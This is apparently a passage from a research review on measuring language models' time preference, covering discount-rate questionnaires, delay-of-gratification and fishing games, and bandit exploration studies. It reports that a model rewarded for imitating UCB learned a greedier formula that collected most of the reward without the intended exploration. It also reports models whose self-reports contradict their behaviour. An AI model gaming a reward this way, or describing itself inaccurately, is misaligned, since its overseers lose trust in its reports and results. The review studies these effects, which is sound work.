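Two of Contreras's other findings bear on the myopic reward questions. First, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −.07. The yes-or-no statements about discount rates and the A-or-B questions about myopia differ similarly, so they might not agree either. Second, self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings from other language models but only .18 with ratings from people, a difference that just reached statistical significance. If a model graded free answers for myopia and its grades matched the self-reports, the match might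 only mean that language models favour similar answers.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, came closest to studying time preference. They studied empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in 25 models, and their definition of impulsiveness includes putting the present before the future. They rewrote statements from human questionnaires as statements about giving advice, for instance that a person should be future-oriented. From these they built 2,262 scenarios in which a user chooses between two actions. In one, a user with some savings asks whether to put them towards retirement or spend a year travelling. Each model gave 20 short recommendations per scenario, and another language model matched each recommendation to one of the two actions.

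All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The comparison used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, so the models were not just giving an obviously correct answer.

The 50% mark has no special meaning here, because whoever writes a scenario decides how tempting each action is. A model could be less impulsive than most people and still exceed 50% if the scenarios made waiting look unappealing. A more informative result is that models' self-reports often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in their advice. Self-reports also often failed to predict the advice of individual models, which were sometimes less likely to follow a statement if they had endorsed it more strongly. But the models were advising other people, and the researchers told them to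 recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Without that instruction, most models frequently hedged. An agent that spends its own budget over many steps might act quite differently.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, reached a similarly negative conclusion using the Big Five, a standard set of broad human traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Models answered the questionnaire coherently, but their scores did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues examined whether the models or the test caused this mismatch. They point out that broad traits only weakly predict specific behaviour even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Earlier studies had also put the questionnaire and the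 task in separate conversations, so a model could not see its questionnaire answers while doing the task.

The new study varied both conditions in 11 models. Besides Big Five personality questions, it used questions about the exact behaviour in each task. For a card game that measures risk-taking, a specific question is whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, and a broad one is whether it sees itself as cautious. The other tasks tested sycophancy (whether a model goes along with others), honesty about its own confidence, and implicit bias.

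When the questions and the task shared a conversation, specific self-reports predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of .40 if implicit bias is left out. The Big Five managed .07 at best on the same three tasks. Separating the conversations changed the results for specific questions a great deal:

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
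|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour after a questionnaire in the same conversation matched its behaviour without one. For sycophancy there was no match, although the self-reports stayed fairly consistent (.59). The questionnaire had evidently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. In a shared conversation, a model that has just expressed an intention may act on it for the same reason it would follow an instruction. Asking first could therefore be useful for influencing an agent, but it is a poor way to find out what the agent would have done anyway.

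For implicit bias, behaviour was almost perfectly stable and self-reports did predict it, but in the wrong direction. A stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses.

Results also varied widely across the 11 models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive overall correlations between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it. An agent told to be a patient investor might therefore describe itself as patient without acting more patiently.

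### Why the conclusions differ

Contreras concludes that self-reports and open-ended behaviour are largely unrelated in current models, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues find a link under some conditions. Contreras asked about general habits and presented each item in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues would also expect little agreement under those conditions, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

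The two studies also measured different correlations. Contreras compared models with each other to see whether those that report more guardedness also behave in a more guarded way. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model about 54 times with different settings, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness, and checked whether its self-report and its behaviour rose and fell together across those runs.

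Self-ratings can track changes in a model's behaviour and still fail to show which of two models is more patient. Suppose model X rates its own patience at 5 under one system prompt and 6 under another, and waits for the larger reward in 20% and 30% of games. Model Y rates itself at 3 and 4, and waits in 60% and 70%. Within each model, a higher rating goes with more waiting, but someone who used the ratings to choose the more patient model would wrongly pick X. Evidence from within models is therefore useful for checking whether a new system prompt has changed an agent, but it gives little support for comparing agents from different developers.

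Taubenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that models' self-reports can predict behaviour poorly even when both concern the same subject, in this case giving advice. However, each self-report statement covered many different scenarios, so the match was looser than with a question about one particular card game.

The myopic reward questions meet none of the favourable conditions. They concern imaginary investments and prizes rather than a task the agent is about to do, and researchers usually want the score to predict behaviour in other conversations. To test self-report more fairly, researchers could describe a particular waiting game to each model, ask in one conversation how long it intends to wait, and run the game in another. The test would need many models and could only work for those that wait about equally long each time they play.

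## Choices between a smaller sooner and a larger later reward

Researchers can learn more about a model's patience by having it choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum after a stated wait than by asking whether it is patient. If its choices follow a pattern, they imply a discount rate, which researchers can compare between models and with people. The rate is simple to calculate, but it is harder to establish that it describes how the model treats the future.

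### From a single choice to a rate

The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published a Monetary Choice Questionnaire for people in 1999. It has 27 items, such as $55 today or $75 in 61 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, a chooser is indifferent between these when 55 = 75/(1 + 61k), which gives

k = (75/55 − 1)/61 ≈ 0.006 per day

An agent with k = 0.005 values the later payment at about $57.50 today, so it waits. An agent with k = 0.013, roughly the average for ordinary adults in Kirby's study, values it at about $41.80 and takes the $55.

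A single answer shows only whether k is above or below 0.006. The other items test other values of k, from about 0.00016 ($54 today or $55 in 117 days) to 0.25 ($20 today or $55 in 7 days). To score the questionnaire, a researcher tries values of k between those of neighbouring items, counts how many of the 27 answers each one predicts, and keeps the value that predicts the most.

Models, like people, do not always give the same answer to the same question. With many noisy choices, researchers usually fit a logistic rule:

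P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(−τ(V − S)))

Here S is the sooner sum, V is the present value of the later one, and τ is how sharply the choices respond to the difference between V and S. When V equals S, the agent waits half the time. For the $55 item and k = 0.005, V exceeds S by about $2.50, so the agent waits 78% of the time if τ is 0.5 per dollar and 99% of the time if τ is 2. Fitting the model means finding the k and τ that make the observed choices most probable. If the fitted τ is close to zero, the choices hardly depend on the amounts, so the fitted k is meaningless.

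A reversal test checks whether an agent switches from the smaller, sooner payment to the larger, later one when both are delayed by the same amount. Hyperbolic discounters can make this switch, but exponential discounters never do. For example, the experimenter offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. An agent that takes the $100 the first time but waits for the $110 the second time has made a reversal.

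This pair only detects hyperbolic discounters whose k is above 0.1, far higher than average, because anyone more patient waits both times. For an agent with k = 0.0016, a better pair is $100 today or $104 in 30 days. The agent values the later sum at $99.20 and takes the $100, but if both payments are delayed by a year, it values them at $63.10 and $63.70 and prefers to wait.

### Models answer a questionnaire for people

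In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people. More recent models look more patient than people, at least on the surface. For *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, researchers gave Kirby's questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Claude and a Gemini model. They told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances.

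| Respondent | k per day | Answers consistent with that k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% |
| People in treatment for heroin use | 0.025 | 94% |

The researchers summarise this as the models discounting 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. The low end of that range comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user, which raised its k to 0.0041. Without that role, the models discounted 5 to 8 times less steeply than the people who did not use drugs.

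The questionnaire has no items with indifference rates between about 0.001 and 0.0025, so any agent whose k falls in that gap gets the same score. The three models with the same score may therefore differ in patience.

A more serious problem is that larger percentage gains come with shorter waits in Kirby's items. An agent could therefore ignore the delay, choose the later sum whenever it was at least 15% larger, and answer all 27 items exactly as someone with k = 0.0016 would. Its answers would be perfectly consistent, and its score would match Claude's and Gemini's.

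The same researchers also ran a more thorough test on the Qwen models. For each item, they kept the sooner sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the sooner one, to find the amount at which the model switched its answer. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both above the human figure of 0.013, which means steeper discounting. The Qwen3-8B figure is weak evidence, because the search found a switching point on only 8 of the 27 items.

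So the same two models look more patient than people on one procedure and less patient on the other. Both results can be right if no single k describes a model, because the original questionnaire tests only one later amount per item. A model that is patient on the printed items may therefore not be as patient at other amounts.

Letting the models reason before they answered did not make them more coherent. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and when the same item offered even less today, it cited inflation as a reason. While playing a heroin user, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. It once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had today, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control. It seems to have drawn on advice about recovery, whereas the patients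 in Kirby's study were more impatient than other people. Both models are small, and the researchers do not claim that other model families behave this way.

### Rates that look like interest rates

The most thorough estimates for large models come from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar. The four delays together had 240 different offers. The researchers gave each model every offer 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials.

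The researchers then looked for the yearly interest rate that best fit each model's choices. At 5% a year, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth the same as $105.13 in a year. An agent that applied this rate consistently would take the $100 if the later offer was below $105.13 and wait if it was above. A graph of how often the agent waits against the size of the later offer would show a single step from 0% to 100% at that amount.

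A real model's curve departs from a perfect step. The researchers measured the area between the curve and the best-fitting step, as a share of the whole graph, and subtracted it from 1. They call the result a reliability score, but it measures how consistent a model's choices are with one rate, not whether a second run would give the same rate. A model that chose at random would score 0.5.

Fish and colleagues publish a rate for every model, but they treat it as meaningful only if the consistency score is high. They also require the model to be competent at the arithmetic. To check this, they told the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply. The 15 models that took this check made the right choice 94–100% of the time. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was no longer available.)

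The implied rates ran from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and consistency from 0.75 to 0.98. Consistency tended to be higher in more recent models. The rates also varied with the delay:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
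| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 behaves much like an exponential discounter with a discount rate of about 5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have much higher discount rates over one month than their overall figures show.

Falling discount rates are a sign of hyperbolic discounting, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had already proposed in *Utility Engineering*. They used forced choices to estimate how much money a model would accept later in place of money now, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers better than an exponential one.

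A simple hyperbola does not explain the rates in the table, though. One that starts at GPT-4o's 12.7% over a month would fall only to 12.0% over a year, but the model's actual rate over a year was 5.7%. A 5.5% interest rate plus a fixed nuisance cost of 60 cents for any delayed payment fits much better, predicting 12.6%, 6.7%, 6.1% and 5.6% for the four delays. Fish and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month because it said keeping track of the payment would be more trouble than the extra $5 was worth to most users.

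Beta-delta discounting with a β of about 0.994 would fit GPT-4o's choices almost as well, since it also applies a one-time penalty to any delay. Higher stakes would help distinguish the two explanations. In a choice involving $10,000, a 60-cent nuisance would hardly matter, while a β of 0.994 would still reduce the delayed reward's value by the same fraction.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the questionnaire scores. Over a 61-day wait, k = 0.0016 per day is equivalent to about 56% a year. An agent with a 5% yearly discount rate would wait on all 27 of Kirby's items, because even the least generous pays nearly 6% a year. Claude and Gemini evidently chose the immediate money on about nine of them. The two studies may not have used the same versions of these models, and their prompts differed, but a tenfold gap between two tests of the same kind is a reason not to treat either number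 as a fixed property of a model.

### Longer waits for less compensation

Fitting a discount formula assumes that delay makes a reward less attractive. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested that assumption with a more flexible logistic rule:

P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b_d·d + b_r·r)))

In this rule, d is the number of days between the two payments, and r is the premium, which is the extra amount in the later payment as a fraction of the sooner one. If the model chooses the later payment less often as the delay grows, b_d should be negative, and if it does so more often as the premium grows, b_r should be positive. If both hold, the premium at which the model is indifferent between the payments should rise with the delay.

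The offers ranged from $6 to $85, with waits of up to 180 days. One set crossed seven pairs of amounts with six pairs of dates so that, unlike in Kirby's items, the size of the premium did not predict the length of the wait.

The premium at which Qwen3-4B was indifferent between the two rewards fell as the wait grew, the opposite of the expected pattern. Most of the other models, which came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, also lacked the expected pattern. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose premium rose with the wait whether or not it reasoned first, although reasoning changed the size of the premium.

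Qwen3-4B had trouble with time in particular, not with comparing sums of money in general. When it reasoned before choosing between a certain payment and a gamble, it switched sharply at the point where the gamble became worth more on average. Yet its answers to Kirby's questionnaire gave a reasonable-looking discount rate (k), and 89% of them were consistent.

The models in this study had at most 70 billion parameters, and the result does not hold for the large models that Fish and colleagues tested. GPT-5, for instance, needed about $100.45 to wait a month and about $128 to wait five years.

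The offers could also have tested for preference reversals, because they include a choice between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, and another between $20 in four weeks and $25 in six. But the logistic rule uses only the gap between the two dates, which is two weeks in both choices, so it cannot detect a reversal.

### A deadline test with a right answer

No answer to a question about taking money now or more money later is simply wrong, so it is hard to tell an unusual preference from a misunderstanding. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* addresses this by adding a deadline. In 960 prompts, each of 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also told the model to pick the option that brought the greatest benefit by a certain time. When this deadline was one, two or five years away, only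 the $20,000 would arrive in time, so even a perfectly patient agent should choose it.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, chose the undeliverable payment 47–53% of the time. The split was nearly even because the model almost always picked whichever option came first, rather than because it was uncertain. Swapping the options changed its answer every time with a two-year deadline, and 94% of the time with a one-year or five-year deadline.

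The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and o3 chose the payment that would arrive by the deadline in 95–100% of cases. The researchers suspect that the Claude models used a crude rule, taking the early payment for any deadline under ten years, because their answers flip abruptly at ten. This flip doesn't distinguish a crude rule from correct reasoning, because the larger payment arrives at ten years and an agent that reasoned correctly would flip there too. The order of the options swayed the smaller Claude models when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away and both payments would arrive in time, which is better evidence for a crude rule. Moving the larger payment to seven or fifteen years would be a cleaner test, because only an agent that checks the delivery date would move its switching point to match.

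Order also matters when there is no deadline and the prompt leaves the choice open:

| Model | Chose the later payment when it came second | When it came first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose whichever payment was listed second, although its average of 55% suggests almost no preference between the two. As with the balanced A-or-B questions about myopia, an average over both orders isn't enough to establish a preference, so researchers also have to report how often the model chooses the same payment when the order is swapped. The consistency score that Fish and colleagues use would identify an agent that chose purely by position, since such an agent would choose the later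 payment half the time whatever the offer and score 0.5.

The table also shows that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 consistently preferred the later payment when there was no deadline, but chose based on the options' position when a deadline required it to work out what would arrive in time. A model can therefore pass an order check on easy questions and fail it on harder ones, so researchers need to run the check on the questions they score.

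GPT-5.4's choices are also a little puzzling. It always waited for $300,000 or $500,000 but waited for $100,000 only 62.5% of the time. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 17% a year. An agent with any discount rate in the range Fish and colleagues report for their 16 models would always wait for that return. Perhaps its choices reflect the risk of a ten-year wait, or an assumption that its user needed money sooner.

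The same paper also locates where one small model represents time preference and shifts its choices by altering its internal activity.

### How far a sentence can shift patience

A short instruction should change a model's discount rate a lot if the rate is a default that users can override, but not if it is a stable trait. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* by telling 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented".

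The researchers gave the models a list of eight questions, each a choice between a few cents soon and a few cents later. The models replied only with the number of the question at which they would first switch to the later payment. The researchers used that number to calculate a discount factor, which was higher for more patient answers and could range from 0.62 to 0.95. The discount factors under the two instructions could therefore differ by at most 0.33.

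Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Some models, including grok-3, gave the same answer every time, while Llama 3.1 8B gave answers spread across the list. The researchers class the two models that followed the instruction as reasoning models, so the score may mostly reflect whether a model understood a rather confusing task.

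Confusion is hard to detect when a model answers with a single number from 1 to 8. Someone who answers eight separate questions can reveal confusion by switching back and forth between the two rewards, but a single number can't show that inconsistency. Even a random number in that range produces a plausible discount factor.

The scale also captures little of the variation among patient agents. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to a choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks, where waiting earns a return of about 67% a year. An agent that applied a 5% annual interest rate would already be at the top of the scale, so telling it to think about the future could not raise its score. A small difference between the two instructions could therefore mean that a model ignored them, or that it was patient to begin with and stayed patient under both.

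The two reasoning models also responded sensibly to other instructions. They were more willing to wait when told to act as a finance minister and less willing when told to imagine living through a disaster. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference to any of them. A discount rate for a model that responds to instructions like these needs to be reported with the prompt that produced it.

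### What the rate might reflect instead

A model gives up nothing when it turns down $100, and some models' reasoning mentions this. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning Qwen3-4B produced when it had to choose $20, $30 or "Indifferent". The reasoning switched repeatedly on whether an AI that cannot receive money should answer "Indifferent", and considered what the user probably expected. It concluded that the answer should be "Indifferent", but the model's final answer was $30.

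To test whether an agent's hypothetical choices match its real ones, an experimenter can offer it a reward it can use. Halfway through a research task, for example, the experimenter could offer the agent 10 extra searches now or 15 after the next stage, and separately present the same offer as hypothetical. If the agent chooses the 10 searches at different rates in the two versions, its hypothetical choices are a poor guide to what it does with its own resources.

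Fish and colleagues had their models choose for a user, so the rates may also reflect a model's estimate of what that user would want rather than its own preferences. Across 36 user names and six models, the names had no significant effect on one-year rates overall, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. However, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices implied a slightly higher rate for names associated with women (13.0%) than for names associated with men (12.3%), which suggests that its choices depended to some degree on assumptions about the user.

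A model can infer little about someone's finances from their name, so a stronger control would repeat the same offers for a user with high-interest debts, for one with ample savings, and for the model itself. A higher discount rate for the user in debt would reflect a judgement about that person's needs. People want that kind of judgement from a financial adviser, and it isn't evidence that the model itself is impatient.

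Alternatively, the model may be applying a textbook interest rate. The implied rates for 14 of the 16 models were between 3.8% and 7.5%, roughly what an economics exercise would assume. This would be a sensible way to choose. Someone who can save and borrow freely at 5% should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient they are, because they can then borrow or save to have the money when they want it. Their choices would show the market rate, not their time preference.

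The arithmetic check by Fish and colleagues shows that models can apply a stated discount rate, but not where the rate they use by default comes from. To find out, an experimenter could mention that the user's bank pays 2% in some prompts and 12% in others, without telling the model to use that figure. If the rate implied by the model's choices follows the bank's, those choices reflect a financial calculation rather than impatience. Using rewards that nobody can lend or borrow, such as finishing a job sooner, would avoid this problem.

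Memorisation is a particular concern with Kirby's questionnaire. It has been in print since 1999, along with its scoring method and many discussions of which answers indicate self-control, and a model may have learned those answers in training. A simple check is to test the model on new items with the same indifference rate. An agent with k = 0.005 waits for $75 in 61 days over $55 today, so it should also wait for $78 in 50 days over $60 today, and for $106 in 10 days over $100 today. If it waits on the published item but not on the new ones, time preference cannot explain the difference.

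The last of those new items would also detect agents that consider only the premium. An agent that ignores delay and waits for any gain of at least 15% would accept the first two offers and refuse the $106. The search for switching points in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* similarly moved the Qwen models away from the printed amounts, and they no longer looked more patient than people. Either memorised answers or the lack of a single discount rate would produce that result. Distinguishing between these explanations would require items that change the amounts and delays while keeping the indifference rate the same.

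## Short games of waiting, exploring and planning ahead

Unlike a money question, which requires one decision about a future it describes, a game requires a series of decisions in which earlier choices affect what the agent can do later. Researchers have built short games in which an agent has to wait for a larger reward, give up reward to learn about unfamiliar options, or foresee where a tempting first move leads. Models often make choices that look short-sighted in the games that require exploring or planning. Most of the evidence suggests that they do so because they are bad at exploring and planning, not because they care little about later rewards.

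### Waiting for two marshmallows

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) turns the marshmallow test for children into a game for agents. At each step, a program tells the agent how many simulated minutes have passed, and the agent answers either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating at any point earns 1 point and ends the game. Waiting until the end, at about 20 minutes, earns 2 points.

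Manakina and colleagues ran the game 19,200 times with one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The agent waited to the end in 76% of runs. In about half of the runs where it ate, it did so at the first opportunity.

The 76% depends heavily on the roles the agents played. Most had an assigned age (child, adult or senior), an assigned attitude to sweets (craving, liking or neutral), or both. Compared with an "adult", a "child" had about 66 times the odds of eating in any given minute, and a "senior" had about 7.5 times the odds. Agents that craved sweets had roughly 30 times the odds of neutral ones. Nearly all agents with neither an age nor an attitude waited. The persona results therefore reflect how the model plays its assigned roles more than its own patience.

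Other changes mattered much less. In half of the conditions, agents could see what others in their group had done, and 75.4% of them waited to the end, compared with 76.3% of those that played alone. Some agents had to ask themselves a question before each decision, which the researchers expected to help, but slightly fewer of them waited (74.1%) than when the questions were optional (77.6%).

Time preference explains at most some of this behaviour. An agent that discounted by more than about 3.5% a minute should eat at once, because 2 points at the end would be worth less to it than 1 point now. An agent that discounted less should never eat, because the remaining wait only gets shorter. But about 12% of all agents waited at first and ate later. A fixed discount rate can't produce that pattern, though random variation in the model's answers or the influence of other agents could.

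The game is weak for ranking models because, without personas, they almost always wait. If one model waited in 99% of runs and another in 99.5%, a researcher would need nearly 4,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and that difference might only reflect rare slips. Adding the personas back would spread out the scores, but mostly because of how each model plays its persona.

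Raising the immediate reward from 1 point to 1.9 would not help much either, because the agent loses nothing by waiting and would still get more, 2 points. In a better version, waiting would use up something the agent needs, such as steps it could take on another task. The test would also need a different story, since models' training data includes a lot of text about the marshmallow test and which choice people admire.

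### Fishing from a shared lake

Harvest games give an agent a practical reason to hold back, because whatever it leaves grows. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 50 tonnes double and fill it again. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, which is too little to repeat the 75-tonne catch.

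All but the strongest models failed to sustain the lake's fish stock, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute these failures largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Agents did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

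An agent may overfish without being impatient. Below the lake's limit, each tonne that an agent leaves becomes two tonnes next month. An agent fishing alone would catch that tonne now only if it valued a tonne next month at less than half a tonne now. But if five agents share next month's catch equally, the one that held back gets only 0.4 tonnes for each tonne it left. A perfectly patient but selfish agent might therefore overfish, unless it expected its restraint to influence the others. A researcher who wants to measure patience should start with one agent fishing alone in its own lake.

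### The cost of trying something new

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The option with the highest average reward so far is usually the best choice for the next round. Trying another will probably earn less now, but what the agent learns may raise its rewards in every later round. An agent is greedy if it always takes the option that has done best so far.

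A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", avoids this by adding a bonus for options that it has rarely tried:

score = average payoff + C·√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and C is the weight on exploring. Suppose option X has averaged 0.8 over ten rounds and option Y paid 0.3 in its only round. With C = 0.5, X scores 1.04 and Y scores 1.07, so UCB tries Y again, while a greedy agent stays with X. Because ln t keeps growing, UCB eventually returns to every option.

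In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to three sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 models. With ten options and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried 65% of the options on average and the smallest tried 40% when they reasoned before each choice. They did almost all of their exploring in the first ten rounds. Without that reasoning, all three tried only about 25% of the options.

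The smallest and largest models went wrong in different ways. When one option appeared repeatedly in the prompt's history, the smallest model chose it 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest did so 14% of the time and otherwise tended to choose the option that had given the best rewards. Both habits lower the exploration score, but copying a frequent option has nothing to do with how a model weighs the future.

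Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right option in its calculations 87% of the time. But in those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it chose the best option it had already tried.

The largest model came close to UCB's results when the researchers made it try every option once at the start, so it could use information once it had some. This doesn't show why the model had failed to collect the information itself, since an impatient agent would also do well after being forced to explore.

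Models also don't always make good use of what they know. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploring options and using existing data separately. Even with tools and summaries, the models they studied used existing data less well than a simple linear regression. The models were more helpful at exploring, at least when there were many options with meaningful names and the model could suggest which to try.

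A total score doesn't show whether a model explored poorly or made poor use of what it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by calculating how much a perfect decision-maker could have earned from the information the model gathered. Suppose the maximum is 100, the model earned 50, and a perfect decision-maker could have earned 60 with the same information. Poor exploration then accounts for 40 of the missing points, and poor use of the information for 10.

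Greedy choices can also be correct. In the last round, for example, an agent has no later round to use what it learns. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that 50 rounds are too few for 20 options, and their larger models did better than UCB in that setting. A lack of exploring counts as a fault only if the game is long enough for exploring to increase the total reward.

### Higher scores from greedier agents

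Training on bandit problems can raise an agent's payoffs while making it more likely to give up on a good option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on problems with five options, then tested them in 64 games of 300 rounds:

| Agent | Average payoff | Rounds in which it chose the best option | Games in which it never chose the best option after round 50 |
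|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| 7B model trained on worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 6% |
| 7B model rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 8% |
| UCB algorithm | 1.04 | 81% | 3% |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

In the last column, the 8% represents only five games and UCB's 3% only two, so the difference could easily be chance. The untrained model's 0% isn't evidence of foresight, because an agent choosing at random would almost never miss the best of five options for 250 rounds.

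The trained model's written reasoning is better evidence that it had become greedier. The model that earned rewards for matching UCB settled on a slightly different formula:

score = average payoff + C·√(ln(n + 1) / n)

The bonus no longer depends on t, so it does not grow while the agent ignores an option. In the earlier example, X still scores 1.04 but Y now scores only 0.72, so the agent never goes back to Y as long as X keeps averaging 0.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that this change occurs because UCB itself nearly always picks the option with the best average late in a game, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitating UCB by doing the same.

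Average payoff and long-term exploration can therefore rank agents differently. The greedy algorithm easily beats the untrained model on average payoff, but it abandons the best option in a quarter of its games, which the average alone doesn't show.

### Models that mean to explore

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble in stronger models. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven search problems from biology, chemistry and materials science. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a small batch of experiments and then saw the results. On average across the problems, no model beat standard statistical methods.

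The models mentioned exploring in their reasoning 92% of the time. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured exploring, and compared the ratings with the experiments the models then proposed. The ratings were unrelated to two of three measures of exploration and only weakly related to the third, which tracked how much new ground a batch covered. The proposals clustered around experiments already listed in the prompt, and more so when the models reasoned first.

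To find the cause, Akke and colleagues removed that list from the prompt. The models could still learn from past results through a statistical tool, which estimated how good each candidate was and how uncertain that estimate was. Models with both the tool and the list still stayed fairly close to earlier experiments. With only the tool, they chose uncertain candidates about as often as a standard exploration algorithm does, and their choices matched their stated intentions better. Explicitly telling models to explore had made no difference. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were unable to explore, rather than unwilling.

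The reasoning alone would be weak support for that conclusion because it is a kind of self-report. Removing the list is a stronger test, since deleting a record of past results shouldn't remove a preference for early reward. But without the list, the models depended on a tool that can recommend uncertain candidates, so some of the extra exploration may have come from the tool. Removing the list also had mixed effects on the final results, so it is unclear whether the extra exploration helped.

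Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested a change that interferes less with the agent's choices, which was to give it a list of untried candidates. The agents had a limited number of noisy laboratory tests to use on new candidates or on retesting promising ones. Without the list, three of the five models used most of their tests on retesting, while another trusted single readings too readily on one of the problems. The list reduced retesting, and on real protein data it led two of the models to much better final choices. It did not change the payoffs or their timing, so it should help an agent that has run out of ideas, but not one that gives later results too little weight.

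In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) scored agents in a set of search games only on the best value they had found by the end. Finding it early earned nothing extra, so impatience is an unlikely explanation for poor scores. In their tree game, some branches offer high values in the first few steps and then level off, while others start low and climb. GPT-5 without its reasoning mode scored only 62% as much as a program a few lines long when given 36 steps, and 79% as much when given 60. Reasoning did not reliably help. With 36 steps, it lowered GPT-5 mini's result from 71% to 56% of the program's score.

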